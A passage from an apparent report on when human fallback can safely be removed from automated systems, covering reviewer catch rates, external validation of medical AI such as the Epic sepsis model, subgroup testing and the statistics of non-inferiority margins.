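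- **Taking over at once.** Grogginess after sleep can last up to 35 minutes. After a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, a pilot typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, and a sleeping pilot would have to wake up and put on a mask in that time.

Fatigue made the first of these more serious. In the other simulator experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot flew alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. The experiment found no effect of grogginess on crews' performance, and they handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as without one. But in that test the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began.

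Rutten and colleagues concluded that equivalent safety between flying with one pilot and flying with two "can currently not be demonstrated". That is weaker than a finding that flying with one pilot is less safe, and manufacturers had withheld details of the systems they planned to use. But EASA placed the burden of proof on those who wanted the change. EASA now plans to focus on new cockpit technology for flights with two pilots, and would want evidence from those flights before considering fewer pilots.

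The second pilot matters mainly in the few minutes when something goes wrong. Comparing average performance might have favoured the proposal, because cruise is usually uneventful and the lone pilot's workload in the fatigue experiment was comfortable or lower.

### Removing a weak fallback or repairing it

Evidence that reviewers miss errors suggests that removing them would do less harm, but it doesn't show that the machine is any safer. In the earlier worked example, a reviewer who caught 60% of the machine's errors prevented a net 1,050 errors per million cases. A reviewer who caught only 39%, as in the coding experiment, would add a net 1,050 because their wrong overrides would outnumber their catches. Removing that reviewer would lower the overall error rate, but the machine would still make 10,000 errors per million cases. In the group where the machine errs 5% of the time, even that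 reviewer would prevent a net 14,750 errors per million cases.

Weak human fallback also makes it easier for the machine alone to match the human and machine together. An operator could give reviewers so many cases that they approve nearly everything, and then show that the machine does just as well without them. This result would justify saving the reviewers' time, but it wouldn't show that the machine is safe enough, which requires an acceptable error rate from the machine alone.

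The alternative is to repair the fallback. Explanations and confidence scores, two popular remedies, made no significant difference in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. Feedback looks more promising. After the programmers saw their results from the first three tasks, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They checked about as often as before, but better understood what their tests revealed. They may have improved partly through practice or because they suspected a trap, and nobody has shown that the gain would last through months of routine work.

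Giving people and AI separate parts of a task in advance may also help, but only three of the pooled experiments did this. Their average result was positive, though too uncertain to rule out a loss. For now, repairing the human fallback needs to be justified by local measurement as much as removing it does.

### Measuring the catch rate

An operator who wants to remove reviewers should first measure how many of the machine's real errors they catch, separately for each type of case. The best test material is past errors that have since come to light, such as when software reported a mammogram as normal and the woman developed cancer soon afterwards. The operator can mix these cases into the ordinary workload without telling reviewers which they are, and stop any wrong decision before it reaches a patient. Invented errors are easier to produce, but they may also be easier to spot than the machine's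 own, which can occur in cases that people find hard too.

The test must also include correct outputs, to show how often reviewers overturn them. For a driver or a pilot, it must take place in a simulator or on a closed track and record the time from the failure to an effective response, because a driver who recognises the danger only after the collision has not caught the error.

About 100 errors of each type are enough to estimate a catch rate to within 10 percentage points. If the machine errs in 1% of cases, collecting 100 real errors takes about 10,000 cases, and someone must establish the right answer in all of them to find the errors that reviewers missed. Planting errors avoids most of that work, but planting them often keeps reviewers unusually alert. At one planted error per 200 outputs, a test with 100 planted errors takes 20,000 outputs, so a small clinic would have to pool its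 results with others. The operator also has to repeat the test, since reviewers' skill and attention may decline as the machine improves.

Reviewers should not count as a safeguard where they catch very little, as in the coding task where they fixed 8% of the defects. That type of case then requires evidence that the machine performs acceptably, whether or not the reviewers stay.

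## Testing on new hospitals, places and times

Whether a person is worth keeping also depends on the machine's own error rate, which developers measure on particular patients at particular hospitals. They usually build the system on part of their data and test it on the rest. Researchers call this internal testing, because both parts come from the same places. External validation tests the finished system on data from places or times that weren't used to build it. While a radiologist still reads every scan, a drop in the system's accuracy at a new hospital shows up as disagreements between the system and the radiologist, but the drop may go unnoticed once the radiologist is gone.

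### What can differ at a new site

Distribution shift in medicine has several common causes. The patients may differ, such as when a model trained on outpatients is used on X-rays of people too ill to leave their beds. The equipment may differ, such as when one scanner stores air as black and another stores it as white. Disease rates may differ, with pneumonia appearing on a third of one hospital's X-rays and one in a hundred of another's. Practice also changes over time. If doctors start ordering a blood test earlier in an illness, a model that treats the order as a danger sign will raise alarms for healthier patients.

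Many of the studies below report the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a model for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.76 on patients from the pandemic's first year but 0.67 on a second set of patients from the same institution that extended eleven months further into the pandemic.

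A change in how common a disease is matters even when the software works as well as before. Suppose the software flags 90% of patients who have the disease (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those who don't (its specificity), and two clinics each use it on 1,000 patients.

| Per 1,000 patients | 10% have the disease | 1% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 90 | 9 |
| False alarms | 90 | 99 |
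| Share of alarms that are false | 50% | 92% |
| Missed cases | 10 | 1 |
| Cleared patients who have the disease | 1 in 82 | 1 in 892 |

False alarms are the familiar problem, and they are worst where the disease is rare. For software that clears patients without a doctor, the bottom row matters more, because the risk of clearing someone who is ill is greatest where the disease is common. Moving this software from the second clinic to the first would make a cleared patient about eleven times as likely to be ill. This is one reason a permission for routine screening, such as Vara's, should not cover women who come in with symptoms.

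### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs start to fail. In 2018 Epic Systems, the largest supplier of patient-record software to American hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high. The model advises clinicians rather than replacing them, but researchers have tested it at unusually many hospitals.

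Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 27,697 patients who had 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the team found 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%), although it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the alerts were right, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis.

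Epic and the University of Michigan researchers measured different things when they tested Epic's sepsis model. According to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and discarded alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Under Epic's definition, a model can score well by detecting signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis, such as antibiotic orders, which the first version used as an input. Such a model would lose much of its accuracy if the doctor were removed. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the findings. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but rested on an imprecise definition.

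*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that results at other hospitals ranged from an AUC of 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that researchers who compared nine hospitals in one network suggested such models may be most useful where patients are less severely ill.

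Epic replaced the model in 2022 with a second version that hospitals can retrain on their own records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, though more than 100 still ran the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, each with its own retrained copy. To compare the copies, they found the score at which each caught 60% of sepsis cases.

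| Health system | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded for lack of a usable score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory (Georgia) | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The new version beat the original at all four sites, where the original's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But no single alert threshold would have suited every site. The last column matters because Epic advises ignoring scores in the first hour if the patient's blood count isn't back. In Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the definition in that hour. If those cases count as misses, the model caught at most 42% of cases there instead of 60%.

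The study's definition of sepsis also depends on clinicians, because it includes only patients for whom they ordered cultures and antibiotics. It leaves out untreated sepsis, and an alert may prompt the orders that later confirm it. A hospital that removed clinicians from this process would lose its means of checking whether the model was right.

Other evaluations of the second version show how much the result depends on the method. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a retrained copy at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals around Boston. The copy ran for more than five months without clinicians seeing its scores. Across 198,494 visits, its AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis was used. Two thirds of the visits were by emergency patients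 who went home without being admitted, and most of those were easy to classify. Under the definition that gave 0.89 overall, the AUC was 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department.

Tuttle and colleagues tested a copy, without retraining it locally, on 31,951 stays at three other hospitals in the Boston area. When they used each patient's highest score, the AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. When they judged every prediction separately, which is closer to what staff experience, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

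### A model that recognised the hospital

The sepsis model's failure could be traced largely to definitions, but a pneumonia model failed for a reason its developers could easily have missed. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The network trained on both had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

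Pneumonia appeared on 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images and 1.2% of the NIH's. More than nine in ten of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, compared with about a fifth of the images without it. A rule that simply ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image had an AUC of 0.861. The network could apply much the same rule, because the hospital could be identified from the X-rays. A second network, trained only to identify the hospital, was right for 99.95% of the NIH images. It relied partly on the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right, but most other regions of the image were enough on their own. When Zech and colleagues tested the pneumonia network on each hospital separately, so that recognising the hospital no longer helped, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

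They then built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. When 5% of the training images from each hospital showed pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new images from the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana. The shortcut improved the internal result while making the network worse at finding pneumonia. Indiana supplied only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are imprecise, but the gap in this experiment is too large to be explained by chance.

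A model built for a single hospital can have the same problem. Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could distinguish the two departments every time. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so a model could use the scanner to help predict it.

External validation can also miss a shortcut that works at every hospital. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A model that has learned to detect the tube will do well on stored images from any hospital, but it will miss the untreated patient who has just arrived in the emergency department and most needs a diagnosis. Catching this requires testing the model on patients at the stage of care where it will make its decisions.

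### Eye screening and unreadable images

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, so people with diabetes need regular eye photographs. Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues (2021), in *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study…*, invited 23 companies to test their software on 311,604 images of 23,724 US veterans in Seattle and Atlanta. Five took part, with seven algorithms that all already had regulatory approval or were in use in clinics somewhere in the world.

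The algorithms' sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86% when measured against the veterans' service's original readings. Those readings could be wrong, so specialists regraded 735 examinations without seeing the original results. On that set, only one algorithm matched the service's human readers on both sensitivity and specificity. Two caught more disease than the readers but raised more false alarms. In readable images, the readers missed no moderate or worse disease, while three algorithms missed significantly more. One of those three caught only 74% of cases at the most advanced stage. The agreement with the companies kept their names secret, so a clinic could not learn from the study which product to avoid. It is also unknown how the 18 companies that did not take part would have done.

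The two cities also differed in image quality. Human readers could not grade 16% of examinations in Seattle, compared with 2.5% in Atlanta, where staff routinely used drops to widen the pupils. Whether staff use these drops may therefore affect how many patients still need a person to examine them.

Google met the same problem in Thailand. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Raumviboonsuk, Chotcomwongse and colleagues, 2019) reported an earlier Thai validation on 25,326 images, all of them gradable. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues then watched nurses use a Google system in eleven clinics. The system rejected more than a fifth of the images, often because nurses had taken them in poor light, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super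 accurate in a lab* (2020). Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, and some nurses thought the trip unnecessary. If a system catches 90% of disease in readable images but rejects 20% of patients, and none of those patients makes the second trip, it catches 72% of the disease overall.

These studies are several years old, and the products have changed since. *Real-World Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, a 2026 review, lists favourable results from clinics and community screening in several countries, though some of the studies used stored datasets. Another 2026 review, *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*, notes that most of the evidence still concerns diagnostic accuracy rather than patient outcomes.

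### How often cleared devices have such evidence

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for public evidence on every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by 5 December 2025. They could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial. Twelve of those had posted results, and three had a trial whose main measure was an outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death or serious illness. In radiology, the field with the most devices, 3 of 1,059 had a registered trial. Of the 34 trials, 23 took place only in the United States and 25 had 500 participants or fewer.

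The main reason is that most devices reach the American market through 510(k), a procedure in which the maker shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules* (2026) reports that 97.1% of 1,016 AI devices took this route and that high-quality clinical trials supported only 3.2%. A device can therefore be cleared because it is substantially equivalent to an older one that nobody tested thoroughly either.

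The figure of three in 1,357 doesn't measure external validation, because a company can test its software on stored scans from five new hospitals without registering a trial. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed unregistered and unpublished studies. They also did not separate devices that act alone from those that advise a doctor. Limited evidence is easier to defend for a device that advises a doctor, because the doctor can reject the advice. It is harder to defend when a hospital treats the same clearance as grounds for removing the doctor.

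Abulibdeh and colleagues propose evidence in stages: tests on varied stored data before clearance, then a study of at least 500 patients in real clinical work, then trials at several centres with at least 2,000 patients. Those totals are too small for uncommon diseases. If 1% of patients have the disease, a study of 500 will contain about five cases, far too few to measure what share of cases the machine misses. A standard should set a minimum number of patients with the disease as well as a minimum total.

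### What a standard should specify

The calculation for failure-free cases also works for hospitals. If four randomly chosen hospitals all pass, the upper bound on the share of hospitals where the machine would fail is 53%. The bound falls to 26% with ten passes and 5% with 59. Few medical validations include nearly that many hospitals, and the sample is seldom random because large teaching hospitals volunteer more often than small rural ones. A developer who can test at only ten sites should choose ones that differ in the ways that have caused failures, such as scanner make, severity of illness, disease frequency and how staff prepare patients.

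The developer should also fix the software version and the alert threshold before the test begins. Zech's team and Wong, Currey and colleagues both set thresholds afterwards, to reach a chosen sensitivity at each site. That is fair for comparing hospitals, but a hospital about to remove its human fallback has to choose a threshold before it knows the correct answers. Lee and colleagues were stricter and had each company send locked software on a computer with no internet connection. Local retraining complicates this rule because a retrained copy is a new version, and results from other hospitals show only that the retraining method tends to work.

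The results should include every patient for whom the machine was meant to decide, even those whose images it rejects or whose scores come too late. The report can count these patients as failures or as cases that a person will still handle, but if it does the latter, the operator has to show that the person will be there. The test data should also come from a later period than the training data. Dutta and colleagues trained their copy on visits from early 2023 and tested it on visits from March to August 2024. They saw no decline in those months, but that is little evidence of how it will perform after the next change of scanner or laboratory, so the hospital should test again after such a change.

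Finally, each site should run the machine on its own patients before removing any human readers. Staff should not see the machine's outputs during this trial, so that the human readings stay independent and can serve as a comparison.

### The cost of a local check

Whether a site can do this check depends mainly on how many patients it has. Lee and colleagues allowed ten minutes for an expert to read and report one eye examination. Where 10% of patients have the disease, finding 100 cases takes about 1,000 examinations, and two experts would need a combined 333 hours to read them all. A clinic that screens 5,000 people a year already spends about 830 hours on reading, so the check would take as many hours as less than five months of its normal reading. A clinic that screens 500 would need two years to collect the cases, and the check would take as many hours as four years of its normal reading.

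A hidden run can require less expert time, because the clinic's own reader is already examining every patient. A second expert can concentrate on the cases where the reader and the machine disagree, but must also read a sample of the cases where they agree, because both may miss the same disease. If they disagree on 200 of 1,000 examinations and the expert also reads 100 of the others, the extra work is 50 hours.

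A small clinic can also test the software on stored images from patients with a confirmed diagnosis. If it uses 30 cases and requires the software to catch at least 23, software that catches 90% of cases will pass 99% of the time, and software that catches only half will almost never pass. But software that catches 80% will pass about three times in four. A test this small can reveal a serious failure at the site, but it can't replace a precise measurement made elsewhere.

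Hospitals need to pool evidence to get that precision, especially for rare forms of a disease. In Seattle, only 22 of 21,797 examinations over about twelve years showed the most advanced retinal damage, so no local check there could have measured how often software misses it. Hospitals that share equipment, record systems and routines can reasonably pool their cases. The two small rural hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study had 102 sepsis cases between them, enough for a rough combined estimate that they could compare with results from the larger hospitals on the same system.

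A hospital can't learn from pooled data how many of its own images the software will reject, how common the disease is among its patients or which threshold suits them. The rejection rate is easy to measure because it needs no expert readings, and running the software for a few weeks with its results hidden is usually enough. Setting a threshold requires confirmed cases, and a site with too few should keep its human reader until comparable sites can supply the rest.

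## Testing each subgroup separately

Even with enough confirmed cases, a site that looks only at overall results can miss the software's poor performance on a small subgroup, because the subgroup has little effect on the average. A radiologist reading the same scans may be catching most of what the software misses in that subgroup.

### Patients whom software wrongly clears

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained models on three American collections totalling 707,626 chest X-rays. They counted how often a model labelled an ill patient as having "no finding", which is the dangerous error when software clears scans without a doctor. In the one collection that recorded race and insurance, the models made this error more often for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients,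 and people on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. The error was often even more common among patients who belonged to two of these groups. The same groups had fewer false alarms, so the models were labelling them healthy too often, not just making more mistakes because their images were harder to classify.

The pattern differed in the National Institutes of Health collection, where men and patients over 80 had the highest rates, but the figure for patients over 80 came from only 37 images. The reference answers are also imperfect, because programs extracted them from doctors' reports, and doctors underdiagnose some of the same groups.

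The choice of measure can reverse which subgroup does better. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also calculated the share of cleared patients who were ill. On that measure, women did better than men and the young better than the old, because fewer of them were ill to begin with. The first measure matters to patients who are ill and the second to those who have just been cleared, so a test plan has to specify the measure before anyone sees the results.

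Neither measure shows whether a radiologist would have done better. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the model CheXzero with three radiologists on 666 chest X-rays. For the three conditions the paper highlights, the model was about as accurate as the radiologists or better. But its rate of missed disease differed more between men and women, old and young, and Black and white patients than the radiologists' did. If the 666 images had the same racial mix as the collection they came from, only about 36 showed Black patients, so the size of the racial gap is uncertain. A wider gap also doesn't prove that removing the radiologists would harm any group, since a model could miss less disease than radiologists in every group and still be more uneven. The decision to remove a radiologist depends on the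 miss rate within each group, with and without the radiologist.

### Children, and women at night

*Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight research programs that find pedestrians in street images. On average, the programs missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults, partly because children take up less of the image. One of the weaker programs missed 53% of children and 37% of adults, while the two most accurate missed 26% of children and about 5% of adults. The more accurate programs missed fewer people in both groups, but the proportional drop was much larger for adults.

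At night the average miss rates rose to 63.2% for children and 37.7% for adults. The programs missed men and women at similar rates across all images, but at night they missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men, and the difference was statistically significant for six of the eight programs.

These figures don't measure the risk from any robotaxi fleet. The programs examined single images, while a robotaxi follows people over many frames and usually has other sensors. Only 591 of the 20,115 pedestrians labelled by age were children, and the main set of night images included only 68 children. The results are more useful as a guide to which groups a fleet operator should test. After detecting a pedestrian, a vehicle must also decide whether to give way. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) concerns whether language models acting as the driver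 give way to some pedestrians less readily than to others, as human drivers do.

### Groups that nobody has labelled

All these comparisons relied on records of each person's age, sex or race. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied what happens when nobody has recorded the characteristic that matters. A model can then do badly on subsets of the data that nobody has recognised, a problem they call hidden stratification.

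The main example is the collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest tube. A radiologist who reviewed one model's errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no tube, and then labelled the images by whether a tube was present. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients with a tube and 0.77 for those without. Four in five of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a tube, so the overall AUC mostly reflected the model's performance on treated patients, even though untreated patients were in far more danger.

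The relevant groups need not be legally protected ones. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, sorted 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities by posture. Detection programs did worse on people with their legs parallel or their elbows straight, and on people facing sideways to the car, as people crossing in front of it usually do.

### Corrections that fail at the next hospital

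Once developers know about a gap between subgroups, they can retrain the model to narrow it. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 chest X-ray models on images from Boston, many with methods designed to do this. On new images from the same source, several methods closed the gaps with little loss of overall accuracy.

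The team then tested the models on X-rays from other places, for 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a patient characteristic. In five of the 16, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more, fairness in Boston was weakly related to fairness elsewhere. Separately, a model trained at Stanford performed almost equally well for men and women there. On the Boston images, the rate at which it wrongly cleared ill patients rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men. A hospital therefore has to repeat the subgroup tests on its own patients, or on patients from very similar hospitals, even if the developer has already corrected the model.

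Yang and colleagues also warn of "leveling down", in which a model's performance becomes more equal across groups by getting worse for the group it served best. Such a model would score better under a rule based only on the gap between groups.

### The oximeter test

Regulators have come closest to a proper test for each group with the pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a finger. Some are less accurate on dark skin, especially when oxygen is low. A nurse may notice that a patient is struggling to breathe despite a good reading, but a program that adjusted the oxygen supply from the reading alone would miss this.

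In a critique republished in Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*, the physician Michael Lipnick and colleagues note that the American guidance of 2013 asked for tests on as few as ten healthy adults, two of them with dark skin. The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a non-binding draft, asks for at least 150 people, with a quarter or more in each of three ranges of skin tone. It also asks that the average error in any two ranges differ by less than 3.5 percentage points when blood oxygen is between 70% and 85%, and by less than 1.5 points above 85%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference must lie wholly within the limit, so a maker with too little data fails.

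Lipnick and colleagues welcome the change but find gaps in it. Investigators may judge skin tone by eye for much of the sample, so a study could pass with only about 19 of its 150 participants having skin that an instrument measures as dark. Makers may also warm the participants' hands, which strengthens the signal and might mask a difference between skin tones. Lipnick and colleagues expect that only one or two companies could soon run studies this large, which might raise prices and reduce access to oximeters.

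An overall figure cannot replace the comparison between groups. *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026) gives the new sensor's error as 1.6% "across diverse skin tones". A sensor with an error of 1.2% in three quarters of people and 2.5% in the rest would also score about 1.6% on this measure. Such reporting is common, and *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* notes that validation studies of imaging software often include little information about subgroups.

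### Choosing the groups and the margins

The FDA's draft compares people with dark skin to people with light skin. A test for removing human fallback has to compare, within each group, the machine alone with the machine and a person together. This is a non-inferiority test, which the machine passes in a group if the data show that it is worse than the two together by no more than a margin fixed in advance.

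Testers can choose the groups from the law, from failures of similar systems, and from physical reasons to expect trouble, such as a child's height or the way skin absorbs light. They should add combinations that have a plausible reason to matter, such as children at night. Testing every combination would take far too many cases, for the reasons given in the section on statistical theory.

Someone other than the seller should set the margin for each group, based on the group's current miss rate and how serious the error is. If the pair misses 10% of disease in a group, a margin of 3 percentage points allows the machine to miss just under 13%. If the pair misses 2%, the same margin allows the miss rate to more than double.

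Testers need to collect extra cases from small groups. For example, a hospital can collect every child's scan from the past five years but only a sample of the adults' scans. When the testers calculate the overall average, they must weight the children's results to match children's usual share of scans. They should also check that the extra cases are typical, because scans from a specialist children's hospital may show rarer illnesses and be taken by staff with more practice at scanning children.

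### Why "no significant difference" is weak evidence

Developers often report that they found no significant difference between groups, or between the machine and the people it would replace. In a small group, this is very weak evidence that no difference exists. Suppose 100 patients in the group have the disease, and testers record the software's decisions both alone and with a doctor. The software alone misses 15. The doctor catches 7 of those but wrongly overrules the software on 2 others, so together they miss 10.

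Removing the doctor would therefore add 5 missed cases per 100, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 11. Because the interval includes zero, the developer can truthfully report no significant difference. But it also includes 11 extra misses, which would more than double the pair's total. The software fails with a margin of 3 because the top of the interval is well above that.

Even if the doctor had caught four of the software's misses and caused four new ones, the interval would still reach almost 6, and the tie would not be enough to pass. A machine that is truly as good as the pair would need to be tested on roughly 700 patients with the disease to have an 80% chance of passing. Finding no significant difference is easier with fewer patients, so accepting that result as proof of equality rewards developers for testing fewer patients.

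Very large samples have the opposite problem. Khoshkdahan and colleagues point out that with more than 100,000 pedestrians, even trivial differences become statistically significant, so they also report the size of each difference. Using a margin deals with both problems because it tests whether the difference could be large enough to matter.

### Borrowing evidence from other groups

When a group is too small to test alone, statisticians can use a hierarchical model, which assumes that the groups are related and pulls each group's result towards the overall one. In a simple version, a group with n cases gets the estimate

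(n × the group's own rate + m × the overall rate) ÷ (n + m)

where m is the weight of the overall rate, expressed as a number of cases. The model sets m according to how much the groups vary. If they are much alike, m is large.

This protects against false alarms, since a few unlucky cases can make a small group's miss rate look high. But it can also hide a real failure. Suppose the software misses 10% of disease cases overall but 6 of 20 (30%) in one group. If m is 80, the model estimates the group's miss rate at 14%, with a 95% interval of about 8% to 21%. The group's data alone give an interval of about 12% to 54%. The model's interval is narrower because it depends on the assumption that this group resembles the others. The more alike the other groups are, the further the model moves an unusual group's estimate toward the overall rate.

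Pooling subgroups is easier to defend when there is reason to expect them to be similar, such as patients aged 40 to 50 and those aged 50 to 60. It is a poor basis for removing human fallback for a group that testers singled out because they expected it to be different. In either case, the developer should publish the group's own result beside the pooled one.

### Searching for unknown weak groups

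Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to search for groups that nobody has listed. In one, experts label the test cases in much finer detail, but they only label what they think of. Labeling a set of hip X-rays this way showed that a model that found 98% of fractures overall found 90% of the subtle ones. In another, a reviewer looks through the errors for a pattern, as the radiologist did with chest tubes, but can easily miss a rare one.

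The third way is to have a program sort the cases into clusters and compare their error rates. For collapsed lungs, 84% of the images in a cluster with few errors showed a chest tube, compared with 17% in a cluster with many errors. The same method failed on X-rays of limbs, where the clusters barely differed in the features that mattered. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that these programs usually sort images by the model's own internal features, but models learn in training to ignore irrelevant variation. A subtle difference in how a scanner took the image may therefore cause errors without showing up in the clusters.

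Any group found in this way needs confirmation on fresh data. If a program divides 5,000 cases into 100 clusters of 50, and the true error rate is 10% in all of them, the worst cluster will typically have about 11 errors by chance, more than twice the expected 5. To confirm a weakness, testers should describe the group in words that let someone else recognise it, collect new cases that fit the description, and measure the error rate again. The operator also needs the description to recognise these cases in advance and keep human fallback for them.

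### Whether any group may be made worse off

Even after good testing, someone must decide what to do if the machine is better overall but worse, or possibly worse, for one group. Koopman and Widen think people are unlikely to accept risk being shifted onto an identifiable group, such as road workers, people with limited mobility or people in distinctive ethnic clothing. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission heard from pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and horse riders, and expected the government's safety standard to reflect the principle that no group should face more risk than it does now. The 2020 European report that Koopman and Widen cite goes further and suggests that automated cars should reduce existing inequalities in risk.

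Developers who answered the Commissions argued against strict standards. Five AI, a British self-driving company, warned that too high an initial standard would be impossible to meet, or to prove, before deployment. The engineering firm HORIBA MIRA thought it unreasonable to require a statistically valid comparison of accident rates before approval. Both were discussing overall safety, but the objection is stronger for small groups, where even a machine as good as the pair will usually fail the test. Delay can also hurt the group the rule is meant to protect if the machine would serve it better. The present arrangement may also be a poor standard of fairness, since doctors already underdiagnose some of these patients.

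The difficulty of proof is a good objection only where the evidence is thin. If the data show that children will be worse off, other people's gains would have to justify that harm, and they are a weak justification when the children get none of the benefit. If the data can't settle the matter, a strict rule may deny everyone a better service. A lax rule, or a wider margin for small groups, exposes the smallest groups to the least-tested risk because they are small. The strict rule seems right for groups that testers have specific reason to worry about, but nobody could apply it to every group that a computer might construct.

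### Removing the person group by group

An operator can avoid part of this conflict by removing human fallback only where there is enough evidence. In the worked example at the start, keeping fallback for the weak group alone left fewer errors than keeping it for everyone or removing it entirely. But the operator has to sort the cases first, which is easier in some settings than others.

A robotaxi can't keep a safety driver only for the moments when a child steps into the road. Its operator can instead restrict where and when it runs, for example by keeping driverless cars away from schools at the end of the school day, but families there lose the service. A clinic can easily sort patients by age. Sorting them by race is much harder to defend because racial boundaries are unclear and people don't always describe their race consistently, as Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues observe. Where skin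 colour affects the device, an instrument can measure skin colour directly.

Removing human fallback for some groups but not others also creates unequal service. If most patients get a result in minutes and the rest wait two weeks for a radiologist, the people who wait are those whom researchers have already studied too little, though their readings may be safer. Two weeks might be acceptable in routine screening, but a patient with a collapsed lung can't wait that long. Radiologists also cost more per case once the system handles most of the work, so an operator may be tempted to stop serving the remaining patients.

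The arrangement does keep producing the missing evidence, because people and software continue to judge the same cases in the groups with too little data. If a group supplies 35 patients with the disease each year at one hospital, reaching 700 takes 20 years, though 20 similar hospitals could together do it in one. A company that already earns money from the larger groups has little reason to pay for that work. A regulator could create a reason by approving the removal of human fallback for the larger groups on condition that the company collects the rest of the evidence by a set date, and letting the approval lapse if it doesn't.

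## Simulation and the search for rare failures

Some conditions are so rare that even a group of hospitals or a large fleet would wait years for enough examples. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) argues that learning from crashes alone is statistically inefficient, so accident records help little. Testers therefore deliberately search for dangerous cases or create them. Most of this work concerns cars.

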